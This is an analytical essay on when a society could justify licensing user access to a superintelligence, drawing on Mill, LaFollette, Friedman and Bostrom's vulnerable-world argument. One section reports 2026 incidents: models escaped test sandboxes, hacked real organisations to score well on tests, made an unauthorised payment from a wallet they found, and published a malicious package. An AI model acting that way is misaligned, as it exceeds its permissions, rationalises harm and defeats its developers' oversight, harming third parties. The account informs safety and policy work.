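# Licensing access to a superintelligence: when a society could justify deciding who may use it

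## The question, the imagined system and the kinds of licence

Licensing access to a superintelligence would mean forbidding people and organisations to use it without permission from an authority, which could later withdraw that permission. A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds human ability in most kinds of work. Governments already license drivers, doctors and, in many places, gun owners, and few people object to every such scheme. But a superintelligence would be useful for nearly everything, so a person without a licence to use one would lose far more than a person without a driving licence does. The question is whether a society could justify that loss to the people who bear it, and on what terms.

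Definitions of superintelligence vary. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) uses the word for future systems “dramatically more capable than even AGI”, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a system roughly as able as a person in all areas. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, has a stricter definition. It requires that the AI can work on its own for long stretches towards broad objectives, that it matches or exceeds people across most domains, and that it might alter itself in ways that escape human control. The system imagined in this report's question, the one-day system, can complete almost any intellectual or physical task within a day. It has the first two of these properties, and the question does not assume the third.

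### What the one-day system can do

“Almost any task” covers whatever a skilled person or a large organisation could do given enough time, and much that nobody has managed yet. The system could design a drug, write a bank's software, or find the weak points in a power grid's software. It could not do what physics rules out, and presumably it could not finish tasks that consist of other people's decisions. For example, it might draft a treaty within a day, but governments would still have to sign it.

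For intellectual work, “in a day” is an assumption about speed. It leaves open how many tasks the system can take on at once. If the hardware can handle only a limited number of requests, somebody has to choose among them even when none is dangerous.

The assumption is much stronger for physical work. Uncaged Minds' online essay *To What Extent Is Intelligence the Bottleneck?* uses the example of city planning, where even perfect designs for buildings and factories would be constrained by existing infrastructure, construction times and safety standards. Concrete keeps hardening for weeks, and cells in a dish divide at their own rate. To finish physical tasks in a day, a system would need robots, laboratories, materials and energy already in place and under its control, and some processes still cannot be sped up. The sensible reading is that the system does the whole job within the day if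 the equipment exists and the process is quick. Otherwise, it does the thinking within the day and gives instructions that people and machines carry out at roughly the usual pace.

A slow physical stage matters for licensing because it gives a society a second place to stop a harmful project, at the laboratory or the chemical supplier. Fraud and attacks on computer networks have almost no physical stage, so the one-day assumption fully applies to them.

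People disagree about whether superintelligence already exists. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman write that AI already speeds up scientific discovery and helps people find treatments for diseases, but they treat superintelligence as still ahead. Clifford Sosin, quoted on the economics blog Noahpinion, holds that it has arrived and that most people missed it because it "turned out to be kind of incremental". The same post describes decent but unremarkable productivity growth and no significant disruption of employment. Much of this disagreement is about what the word means. If a one-day system were in general use, productivity would surely be growing faster, so by that standard the system is not here, or at least not in ordinary use.

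### Registration, certification, licence and ban

In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the economist Milton Friedman distinguished three levels of control over an occupation, and the same distinctions apply well to the use of a machine.

Under registration, people who engage in an activity must put their names on an official list, and the authority cannot turn away anyone willing to do so. Friedman's example is a taxi driver with a number in the cab, which a passenger can use to identify the driver after a robbery. Under certification, an agency attests that a person has certain skills but cannot stop anyone else from practising. In most American states in Friedman's day, anybody could work as an accountant, but only those who had passed a test could call themselves certified public accountants. Under licensing, a person must get permission from a recognised authority, usually by passing a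 test, and anyone who practises without it risks a fine or jail, as an unlicensed physician does. A ban, which Friedman's scheme does not include, forbids the activity to everyone, with no procedure for getting permission.

Only a licence requirement or a ban would keep people from using the one-day system. If a government merely registered users, anyone who gave a name could use it, though the police would have a list to start from after an attack. Certification would let a hospital insist on a trained operator, but a poisoner could still log in without a certificate. Certification therefore helps customers choose an operator but doesn't protect strangers from harm caused by someone else's use of the system.

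Governments' labels are a poor guide to which of these they have adopted. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) defines a licence as permission to do something otherwise illegal. It says that licensing typically involves serious review beforehand, while registration is closer to a formality that helps the government monitor an activity. It adds that the line between them often blurs. American pesticide “registration”, for instance, depends on a detailed weighing of costs and benefits, which makes it a licence in practice. A better test is whether the authority can refuse someone who has filled in the form correctly. Licensing also differs from mandatory standards, which govern how people carry out an activity rather than who may do it (*AI Model Registries*, 2024).

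*Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) treats licensing and bans as closely related, because under licensing an activity is unlawful until the applicant shows that it should be allowed. A prosecutor in a criminal case must prove after the event that somebody did wrong, but a licensing authority can refuse a person who has never harmed anyone. Licensing also invites a complaint of unequal treatment that a ban does not, because it allows some people what it denies to others.

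Licences also differ in how much freedom they leave to the licensor, which is the government, company or independent body that grants, refuses and withdraws them. A rule-bound licence must go to anyone who meets published conditions, while a discretionary licence may be refused on the licensor's own judgement. Of the examples that Guha and colleagues give, occupational licences with set courses and examinations are closer to the rule-bound kind, and export licences, which officials decide case by case, are closer to the discretionary kind.

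### Licensing developers and licensing users

The law regulates the car that a maker sells and separately licenses the driver. AI allows the same division. A developer licence permits a company to train or release a model, while a user licence permits a person or organisation to use a system that already exists. The question about the one-day system concerns user licences, but most of the earlier literature does not. Guha and colleagues surveyed proposals for licensing AI, many of them from 2023, and found that most would require a licence to deploy a risky model.

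OpenAI's 2023 post is the best-known example that deals with superintelligence by name. In it, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wanted an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The authority would oversee any development effort above a certain threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict “degrees of deployment”. Below the threshold, companies and open-source projects would need no licence. Individual users would keep a lot of control over how their AI behaves, within broad limits that people around the world would set democratically. The power to restrict deployment is the only part of the proposal that might have included limits on users, and the three did not develop it.

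*AI Licensing for a Better Future* proposes a domestic version. This open letter to congressional leaders, from the youth movement Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, backs a tiered federal licensing regime with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. Before an advanced system could be authorised, its developer would have to show that it was “ethical, fair, safe, and reliable” and that its likely benefits outweighed its risks. Here too the developer is the applicant, and the scheme includes no checks on customers once the model has passed.

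Neither scheme came about. Altman had urged the US Senate in 2023 to create a federal agency to license and audit AI models (Fortune, 2025), but in May 2025 he told senators that prior government approval of models would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025). Hawley and Blumenthal, whose earlier framework the open letter had supported, also retreated somewhat. Their US Senate bill of September 2025 would require developers of the largest models to join a federal testing programme before deployment or face fines of at least $1,000,000 a day. It mentions licensing only as a subject for later recommendations by the Secretary of Energy. The bill tracker Legisletter's *S. 2938* shows no action since the bill went to committee on the day the senators introduced it.

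Rules and proposals in 2026 still targeted developers. A presidential order in June set up a voluntary review of new models and gave the government no authority to block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). But by October, Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) described the administration's unpublished framework as de facto licensing of models. OpenAI's November proposal asks AI companies to agree on limits to how much smarter than people a superintelligence may be. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't specify a first limit, who would check compliance or any penalty.

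The difficulty of setting standards for developer licences is a reason to consider licensing users. A regulator can crash-test a car because everyone knows roughly what cars do. Guha and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model has no particular task, so nobody can list its uses when it is new, which makes it hard to write a standard for approving it. This problem would be worst with the one-day system, since the same ability serves a cancer researcher and a poisoner. A user licence at least lets the authority consider who wants access and why.

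A few writers have moved in that direction. Stanford Law School's *Licensing Powerful and Complex AI*, a short post, proposes a licence to “develop-and-operate” and gives the example of a hospital that would not dare use a diagnostic program without a licence because of the liability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) sorts systems by the people they serve. Students and the general public would get small models with as few restrictions as possible, while researchers and businesses that need more capability might have to register, prove their identity and accept monitoring.

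### Open weights and hosted access

Whether anyone can enforce a user licence depends first on where the model runs. A model's weights are the numerical parameters it learns in training, which determine what it does. If a developer publishes them, making the model open-weights, anyone can download it, run it on their own machines without asking permission, and alter it, including by removing its safeguards. The developer cannot then cut off a user's access.

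With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's servers. The user sends a request over the network and gets back the result. Because every request goes through those servers, the provider can refuse applicants, watch for misuse (deliberate use of the system to harm others) and close accounts.

Providers already have most of what they would need to license users. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes "per-deployment licensing", in which a platform restricts use to identified, authorised customers under documented terms and has set procedures for revoking access. The platform can grant access to a whole organisation, to one project, or to a single key, the string of characters that a customer's software uses to identify itself. At present, access often depends only on payment. OpenAI's five paid tiers, for example, open once a customer has paid $5, $50, $100, $250 and $1,000 respectively.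 If the company checked the applicant instead of requiring payment, it would be running something very like a user licence, although a company's terms bind only its own customers and do not make it unlawful to get the same capability elsewhere.

One possible way to control the use of a model whose weights have been published or stolen is to control the chips it runs on. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes AI chips that would perform certain actions, or run at all, only with a cryptographic licence that expires unless an authority renews it. Somebody who had downloaded a model but owned only such chips would still need the authority's permission to use it. The idea fails if the model also runs on ordinary chips, and its leading example is the licensing of very large training runs, which again controls developers. So a user licence for the one-day system more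 or less requires hosted access and weights that nobody has published or stolen.

### What a defender of licensing has to show

This report first assumes a system that does what its user asks. The user's intentions matter most in that case, so it is the case most favourable to licensing. If the system pursued aims of its own, choosing careful users would give little protection, and the argument would be about whether to build it. That is a real worry. In its 2023 post, OpenAI called the technical problem of making a superintelligence safe an open research question, and Constantin reports that in September 2026 the company paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. If the system instead reliably refused harmful requests, open access (use by anyone on ordinary commercial terms, without prior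 approval) might be harmless and a licence pointless. The report must drop the assumption of obedience when it compares licensing with its alternatives, because built-in refusals are one of them.

A defender also needs some principle about when a society may require a licence for anything. Given one, the rest of the case has six parts:

1. Open access would do grave harm, and to people other than the user.
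2. No other measure would prevent that harm as well at a lower cost to everyone's freedom. The rivals include safeguards in the system itself, punishment after the event, controls on dangerous materials and better defences.
3. The licensor can tell, by some workable test, who should have access and for what. Licences for cars, guns, pathogens and professions are the main evidence on how well such tests do.
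4. The restriction holds for long enough to be worth having. If the people it is meant to stop can soon get an equivalent system somewhere else, the licence burdens only those who obey it.
5. Rules bind the licensor, who will otherwise be able to reward friends and shut out rivals, and something also keeps the licensed users from turning their advantage into power over everyone else.
6. The people left out get a fair settlement, which probably means a share of what the system produces and some say in how it spends its limited time.

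## When a society may require a licence for anything

Legislatures rarely state a general rule for which activities need a licence. In *Licensing Parents* (1980), the philosopher Hugh LaFollette tried to supply one. He used it to argue that the state should require a licence to raise children, a conclusion he expected many readers to find silly or even morally perverse. Because he drew the rule from the existing licences for drivers, doctors and lawyers, it is useful even to readers who reject that conclusion.

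### LaFollette's three conditions

On LaFollette's account, a society should license an activity if:

1. the activity can harm other people (the harm condition),
2. doing it safely takes a certain competence (the competence condition), and
3. there is a moderately reliable procedure for finding out who has that competence (the test condition).

A licence is desirable in theory when an activity can harm people and requires competence. LaFollette concludes that society ought, all things considered, to require one only if it can also test for that competence. Driving meets all three conditions, because bad drivers kill people, good driving takes skill, and an examiner in the passenger seat can more or less see who has it. He thinks raising children meets them too. By his figures, parents in the United States physically abused or neglected more than half a million children a year. He counts knowledge,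 energy, temperament and stability as parts of a parent's competence, so the term covers character as well as skill.

LaFollette concedes that any licensing test will make mistakes, as the driving test does. Some good drivers fail because they are nervous, some bad ones pass by luck, and the test barely measures a driver's sense of responsibility. Yet few people conclude that anyone should be free to drive. But he thinks that if a licensing procedure is faulty enough, society should stop requiring the licence until it has a better procedure.

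According to a footnote in the paper, how accurate a licensing test must be depends on how much harm the activity could do and how much the licence would constrain people. If the activity could do only a little harm and the constraint is heavy, the test should be extremely accurate. If the activity could do enormous harm and the constraint is minor, a much less reliable test is acceptable.

LaFollette's test would only have to identify the very bad parents, not rank the rest, which is less than critics tend to assume. As evidence that this might be possible, he cites a short questionnaire from Nashville General Hospital that put 20 percent of those interviewed in a risk group. A year later, serious breakdowns between parent and child were four to five times as common in that group as among the others. People who failed LaFollette's test could retake it as often as they liked.

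*Licensing parents revisited* (LaFollette, 2010) kept the comparison with professionals but changed the conditions. The revised conditions, quoted in *A Non-Ethical Argument Against Parental Licensing* (Pušić, 2016), are that the activity may do significant, life-altering harm to the people it serves, that performing it safely requires competence, as before, and that the benefits of the licensing programme outweigh any theoretical reasons against it. A reliable test is no longer a separate condition, but presumably it is now part of the weighing, since a programme with a poor test would bring few benefits.

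In 1980 LaFollette argued for forbidding unlicensed people to raise children, though he said he would accept tax incentives and closer scrutiny if they protected children equally well. By 2010 he was proposing tax breaks for parents who qualified for a licence and no penalty for anyone else. In Friedman's terms this is certification with a subsidy. A similar scheme would not keep a poisoner away from the one-day system, because people without a licence could still use it.

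### Mill on the sale of poisons

John Stuart Mill discussed a closer parallel, the sale of poisons, which have many honest uses but also make murder easy. In the last chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), he holds that only damage to others, or the probability of it, can justify society's interference with what someone does, and that even this does not always justify it.

Mill writes that the state could rightly ban poison if people bought it only to commit murder. But people also want it for innocent and useful purposes, and a restriction aimed at murderers would affect these buyers too. He accepts a compulsory warning label, since no buyer could want to be unaware that the product is poisonous. But he objects to requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because that would make poison always expensive and sometimes impossible to get for legitimate uses.

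For the sale of poisons, John Stuart Mill proposed what Jeremy Bentham called "preappointed evidence", a record made at the time of a transaction so that it can serve as proof later. The seller would write down the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the exact kind and quantity of poison, and the purpose the buyer gave. If the buyer had no prescription, the law might also require a third person to be present. This would delay honest buyers by only a few minutes while making it easier to trace a poisoner.

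This preference comes from a general distrust of prevention. Mill thinks a government is much more likely to abuse its power to prevent crimes than its power to punish them, because it can fairly describe almost any legitimate freedom as making some crime easier.

Mill does accept some requirements to get permission in advance. He would let only people of known or vouched-for respectability sell alcohol for drinking on the premises, and would withdraw the licence after repeated disorder. He even accepts laws that forbid a couple to marry unless they can show that they have the means to support a family. But he rejects limiting the number of pubs to reduce temptation, since that inconveniences everyone because of the few who would abuse the opportunity. In the cases he accepts, refusal depends on some fact about the applicant.

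Britain already had a register much like the one Mill described. The *Sale of Arsenic Regulation Act 1851* made sellers record each buyer's name, address and occupation, the quantity and the stated purpose. A buyer the seller did not know had to bring a witness known to them both. The Act seems to have done little good, at least partly for lack of enforcement. Bartrip (1992), in *A "Pennurth of Arsenic for Rat Poison"*, quotes the toxicologist Alfred Taylor, who investigated about twelve years later and called the Act "a dead letter" for public safety. Grocers and village shopkeepers ignored it, and nobody had much reason to prosecute them. Others thought it had merely led poisoners to choose different substances. Parliament responded in 1868 by licensing sellers rather than buyers. It restricted the sale of a range of poisons to qualified pharmacists, whose professional society was keen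 to prosecute unqualified sellers.

The Spectator's *Check upon Poisoning* (1856) went further and called for every buyer to bring a magistrate's permit stating the exact quantity. Its argument was that someone planning a murder would be unlikely to contact the police first. Having to apply for permission is useful in itself, because it deters some people whom no examiner would have caught. But a permit might not have stopped William Palmer, one of the article's own examples, because as a surgeon he could properly have kept poisons for his work.

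Mill's objections to requiring certificates are stronger for a tool with almost unlimited uses. The burden on legitimate users would be much greater, since a certificate for arsenic would have held up people with rats or sheep to treat, whereas a certificate for the one-day system would hold up most kinds of work. The risk of abuse would also be greater, because whoever issued the certificates would have a say in nearly everything people do. Mill's alternative, keeping records, is far easier than it was in 1851. If the system runs on a provider's servers, the provider can record every request.

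A register, however, deters only people who expect to be caught and mind it, and it is mainly useful after the crime. That was tolerable when a poisoner usually killed a few people, but evidence for a trial is much less useful if a single misuse could kill thousands. Mill allows the authorities to step in when someone is evidently preparing a crime, so a provider could read suspicious requests as they arrived without violating his principles. He would probably have favoured open, recorded use for most purposes, and required prior permission only where one misuse would do too much damage to deal with afterwards.

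### The presumption of liberty and the ethics of risk

Mill says that all restraint, simply as restraint, is an evil. This implies a presumption of liberty, under which people may do as they like until somebody shows a good reason to stop them. A licence requirement reverses the presumption, even for people who have never done anything wrong.

LaFollette's first reply is that nobody has an unconditional right to do hazardous things. People have a right to drive only if they are competent, so refusing an incompetent driver takes away nothing he was entitled to. This works for incompetent people, but it is less convincing for competent people who have not proved their competence. Shields (2020), in *Parental Licensing as Harm Reduction*, notes that if the right to raise a child depended on proof, nobody would have that right today, since no country now asks parents for proof. That is absurd.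 An honest person whom the licensor wrongly refuses has lost something, however the licensor defines the right.

LaFollette's other reply is that societies already restrain innocent people when the danger is serious and the restraint is mild. He argues that a person who cannot get a parenting licence loses one specific opportunity but can still vote, campaign and speak on controversial subjects. The same is not true of the one-day system, because somebody without access might be unable to compete for work, check an official's claims or campaign effectively against people who had it. The restraint would be mild only if those left out could get most of the benefits in some other way.

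This is why critics compare such a system to literacy or the printing press rather than to a car. A car does one thing, and the law can define how to do it safely. People read and print for every purpose, including bad ones, and a free society doesn't license either activity, though England required licences for printed books until 1695. LaFollette points out that the law limits speech by prohibiting slander. His example rather helps the critics, because the law penalises slanderers afterwards and doesn't make anyone pass a test before speaking.

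The comparison with printing fails for a different reason, which is that the one-day system would provide the expertise and do much of the work itself. A book on toxins leaves the reader to learn the chemistry, obtain the equipment and do the work, perhaps with helpers who might lose their nerve or go to the police. Having the system is more like having a large, skilled staff that never refuses an order than like being able to read. No society has had to decide whether to license such a staff, because until now anyone who wanted one had to persuade its members to cooperate.

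Another reply is to accept the presumption of liberty and apply it to both sides. Open access would expose people to a danger they had not agreed to, and imposing a serious risk on someone needs a justification even if the harm never happens. A man who fires a rifle across a busy street wrongs the people in it even if he misses. But imposing a risk can't always be wrong, because then nobody could drive to work. Whether a risk is acceptable plausibly depends on how likely and how bad the harm is, whether those exposed can avoid it, and whether they share in the benefits. Pedestrians, for example, put up with traffic partly because they benefit from the ambulances and deliveries that come by road.

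It is hard to say who imposes the risk. Suppose a hundred million people use the system and one in a million of them wants to commit mass murder. A government that allows open access can then be nearly certain that some users are would-be murderers, and should expect about a hundred. But almost all the other users threaten no one. The risk comes from the policy of open access, and most of the people a licence would restrain add to it only by being hard to tell apart from the dangerous few. The argument from risk can therefore justify checking everyone, but it gives less support to refusing a particular person on weak evidence. If the licensor does refuse her, she loses access for the safety of others and has a claim to something in return.

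Even people with a strong presumption of liberty sometimes accept a licence. Andrew Jason Cohen, a libertarian philosopher, disagrees with LaFollette that doctors and lawyers need licences but agrees that parents do. In his blog post *Libertarianism and Parental Licensing*, he argues that licensing parents could reduce total government interference in private life. Someone defending a licence for the one-day system could argue similarly if the alternative is for the state to watch every laboratory, chemical supplier and computer network. One restriction at the point of access might leave people freer overall, depending on how much of the other monitoring a government would give up.

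### How the one-day system fares

The harm condition is the easiest to meet, because an obedient system would also help a user who wanted to poison people. Those at risk would mostly be strangers, so the 1980 wording about harm to others fits better than the 2010 wording about harm to the people an activity serves.

The competence condition is an awkward fit for a superintelligence. A clumsy user might cause accidents, but a system able to do almost any task could presumably work out what a badly phrased request meant. The users to worry about are those who deliberately seek to do something terrible. Since LaFollette counts temperament as part of competence, one can stretch the condition to cover trustworthiness. The licence would then work more like a background check for buying a gun than a driving test.

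The test condition is much harder to meet when a licence depends on predicting someone's behaviour. Frisch raised this objection to licensing parents in 1982, as Pušić reports. A medical or legal licence depends on whether the candidate can do the job now, whereas a parenting licence depends on how someone will behave in years to come. An examiner can watch a learner driver park, but has no similar way to check that someone will refrain from a future attack.

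Shields, following Michael Wald and Michael Sandmire, explains that when few people in a population are dangerous, most of those who fail a test will be harmless, even if the test is fairly good. Suppose a million people apply for a licence, a hundred of them dangerous, and the test catches 90 percent of the dangerous applicants but wrongly fails 5 percent of the rest. The licensor would refuse 90 dangerous people and about 50,000 harmless ones.

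LaFollette's remedy for mistakes was to let people apply again, but this helps dangerous applicants as well as harmless ones. A dangerous applicant with a one-in-ten chance of being wrongly approved on each attempt has about a 65 percent chance of being approved within ten attempts, if the attempts are independent. A society can tolerate that for driving tests, but if a system could help kill thousands, the licensor would have to take earlier refusals into account, which would make a mistaken refusal harder to undo.

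Shields argues that these error rates would not by themselves rule out a licence for parents, because a child's interest in not being abused far outweighs an adult's interest in raising a child. It can therefore be right to disappoint many adults to protect fewer children. The one-day system complicates this argument, because the people refused might also have life and health at stake. A patient with a rare disease, for example, might have used the system to find a treatment. But a licensed hospital could find the treatment and give it to the patient. In this respect a refused user is easier to compensate than a refused parent, because nobody can enjoy being a parent on someone else's behalf.

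LaFollette's footnote does not settle the matter either, because it covers only small harm with a heavy constraint and great harm with a light one. A licence for the one-day system would combine great harm with a heavy constraint. The danger is a reason to tolerate a rough test, but the burden on people who are refused is a reason to require a very accurate one. If nobody can make the test much better, the remaining option is to reduce that burden. For instance, the licence could cover only the most dangerous uses, or people without one could receive the system's benefits through others. The lighter the burden, the closer the case comes to the one in which LaFollette would accept a rough test.

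His conditions also don't require that the restriction work. He assumes, unless someone shows otherwise, that a society could find a reasonable way to enforce parental licences. For software that people might copy or build elsewhere, anyone who defends a licence should surely have to show that it can be enforced.

### When the licence confers power

LaFollette drew up his conditions for cases like driving, where an examiner has little to gain by failing a good driver and a licensed driver has little power over people who take the bus. A licence that gives great power to both its holders and its issuers needs further conditions.

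LaFollette considers the risk that examiners will fail people they dislike. He answers that such abuse is no more likely with parents than with drivers, and that appeals and repeated tests before different officials would limit it. Shields is much less confident, and thinks abuse of the power is one of the best reasons to be wary of parental licences. Governments and churches in Australia took Aboriginal children from their families, and Canada put indigenous children in residential schools to assimilate them. In cases like these, officials who judged parents unfit were often acting on prejudice, and sometimes carrying out a policy of destroying a culture. The temptation to abuse the power would be even greater with the one-day system, because refusing a licence could cripple a business rival or an opposition party.

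Mill had the same worry about the much smaller power to license teachers. In an 1849 letter, printed in *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XIV*, he opposed a plan to require teachers to hold certificates of competence. He predicted that no known unbeliever would ever get one and that socialists would have hardly any chance. He added that he had never seen a body he would trust to declare people incompetent for any profession.

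People can abuse licensing for professional as well as political gain. Bartrip argues that the medical and pharmaceutical professions "hijacked" public alarm about arsenic to advance their own campaigns for a monopoly. Cohen makes the economic argument that licensing always lets professionals charge more by limiting competition. A defender of licensing therefore has to show that the licensor can't easily use refusals for its own ends, which at a minimum requires published grounds, reasons for each decision and an appeal to somebody independent. Even an honest and accurate test would not be enough if the licensor could quietly change it later.

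Mill's principles also apply to licence holders. He holds that the state must keep a vigilant watch over any power it allows one person to have over others. He had husbands and parents in mind, but the duty is at least as clear when the state itself has created the advantage by denying everyone else access.

The remaining addition is fairness to the excluded. Mill thinks that someone who loses a fair competition has no right to compensation, because society gains from letting people compete. But the law forbids a person without a licence to compete with the same tools. The licensor owes her at least the same standard as everyone else. In May 1851 Mill wrote to the Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, to protest against a clause in the arsenic bill that would have barred women from buying arsenic in small quantities. He noted that men outnumbered women four to one in the criminal records, and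 argued that Parliament might as well restrict people with red hair if the last few murderers had happened to have it. He also disliked the idea of restricting everyone, but conceded that it would at least give "an equal measure of justice to all". The Act as passed allowed sales only to adults, of either sex.

Testing everyone equally would not be enough for the one-day system, though. Fifty thousand harmless people could fail an impartial test and be shut out of most skilled work. Their exclusion would make everyone else safer, so everyone else would owe them a share of what the system produces and a quick way to challenge the refusal.

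## How much harm open access would do

Open access to the one-day system could hurt people in three ways. A user could misuse it to harm others deliberately. A user who meant well could cause an accident. Or the system could do damage that nobody asked for while carrying out an ordinary request. A user licence works by choosing who gets access, so it should prevent misuse best, accidents less well and unrequested damage rather little. Adding all three harms together to justify licensing will therefore overstate what a licence can achieve.

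### Accidents

A licence can reduce accidents by limiting how many people attempt hazardous work and by requiring proper facilities. Testing their competence would help less, because experts have accidents too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), describes Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The scientists, who would have passed any competence test, predicted an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would not add to the explosion. Fallout poisoned islanders downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

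A superintelligence would presumably foresee more side effects than people do. But it would let people try many more new things, and it's hard to say which effect would be larger.

Some harm builds up from many small acts, as global warming does. Bostrom treats this as a separate kind of vulnerability, because the people who cause the harm have ordinary motives. Licensing suits this kind of harm poorly, since the licensor would have no reason to refuse any particular applicant. A tax or a limit on the damaging act would work better.

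### What AI agents did unasked in 2026

Unrequested actions are the best documented of the three harms. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026), they were trying to steal information that would help them do well on a test.

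More cases followed, and OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 by mid-October, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June, but OpenAI found or disclosed them only months later. In one, a model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. Its written reasoning included doubts about whether it had permission, but concluded that it could use the wallet because it had found it in public. The model later described the money as "effectively abandoned", and it made an unauthorised payment. OpenAI agents also left roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after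 agents took over a wiki* (2026).

After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident in transcripts that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as serious. In all four incidents, Anthropic had set Claude a hacking exercise and wrongly told it that it had no internet connection. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the public registry that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

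In July Anthropic attributed these incidents mostly to the faulty set-up, but it withdrew that judgement in September. It now thinks the models explained away good evidence that their targets were real ("biased reasoning") and were willing to do harm to finish a task ("recklessness"). In a simulated version of one such exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. A third report, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes milder cases, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and says they had minimal impact.

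A user licence would have prevented almost none of this. In the tests the user was the developer, which would hold the first licence under any scheme. The causes also seem to lie in training. Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who thinks automated graders had rewarded OpenAI's agents for successful cheating. The developer also controls the remedies. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment before the action runs, then ends the task and alerts a person.

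Fewer users would mean fewer runs, but perhaps not few enough. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. These were hacking exercises without the usual safeguards, so suppose ordinary use is a thousand times safer. Ten thousand licensed users who each made a hundred requests a day would still produce an incident every three or four weeks. If the licence also lifted some safeguards, as a security researcher might need, the rate per request could be higher than under open access. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Salib and Goldstein, argues more generally that rules designed to hold people accountable will fail once AI systems can act without human oversight, and a user licence is such a rule.

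### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The argument for restricting access therefore rests mainly on misuse. Bostrom's version, the best known, starts from a thought experiment about nuclear weapons. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce, and only nine states have such bombs. Suppose instead that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Bostrom expects that people would destroy many cities. In his optimistic scenario, governments would try to confiscate the glass and would put everyone under strict surveillance.

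Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. More precisely, the hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless societies leave what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing forbidden things, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary widely. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom regards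 the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

Motives vary, and some actors would destroy civilisation even if it badly harmed them. Bostrom calls this group the apocalyptic residual. They might act out of ideological hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity, or as part of an extortion plot. The group may be a tiny fraction of humanity, but if enough people have the means to destroy civilisation, some of them will probably belong to it. Changing people's motives is slow and uncertain, so policy mostly tries to limit how many people have the means, and licensing users is one way to do that.

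The more each attack destroys, the harder attacks can be to carry out and still endanger a society. In one of Bostrom's examples, five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear device, and most cities would probably survive. In another, five such people need a year to make a disease that could kill billions from a single release. Civilisation would then probably last only a few years, because a single group could end it.

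The one-day system would turn a year of planning and design for five people into a day's work for one, leaving only the physical steps. It would also let more people draw from the urn. At present a dangerous discovery usually takes years of training and a laboratory, and the people who have both are few and fairly visible. Under open access any user could ask for a new discovery, including a user who was hoping for a black ball.

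Bostrom thinks that general protection against black balls would require constant surveillance everywhere and much stronger global governance. But he also suggests narrower measures for biology, including background checks for staff in some laboratories and licences for amateur experimenters. He proposes that a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anybody buy a machine that makes it. This proposal is very close to hosted access under a user licence.

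### Sotos's model

The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, put similar reasoning into a formula. Sotos was trying to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations, and suggested that they destroy themselves with biotechnology. In the model, E is the number of people or groups who could each end civilisation, and P is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. They act independently, and the first attack ends everything. The chance that civilisation survives for y years is then

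(1 − P)^(E × y)

Setting this equal to one half gives the median survival time, which for small P is about 0.7 / (E × P) years. With a million such people and a yearly chance of one in a billion for each, it is about 700 years. Even so, the chance of not surviving the first ten years is 1 percent. Ten thousand people with a yearly chance of one in ten million each give the same results, because only the product of E and P matters.

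To find a realistic E, Sotos searched a database of medical research and found that almost 180,000 people had authored five or more papers on genetic techniques over eight years. Sotos acknowledges that far fewer were engineering organisms, so these are people who might learn to exploit a new method. E also counts only those who could manage the whole attack, including delivery. By that standard, E for nuclear weapons is about 2, the leaders of the United States and Russia, even though bomb designs are comparatively well known. The one-day system would affect this step most. If it supplied the missing expertise to anyone who asked, E could rise from a handful towards the number of users.

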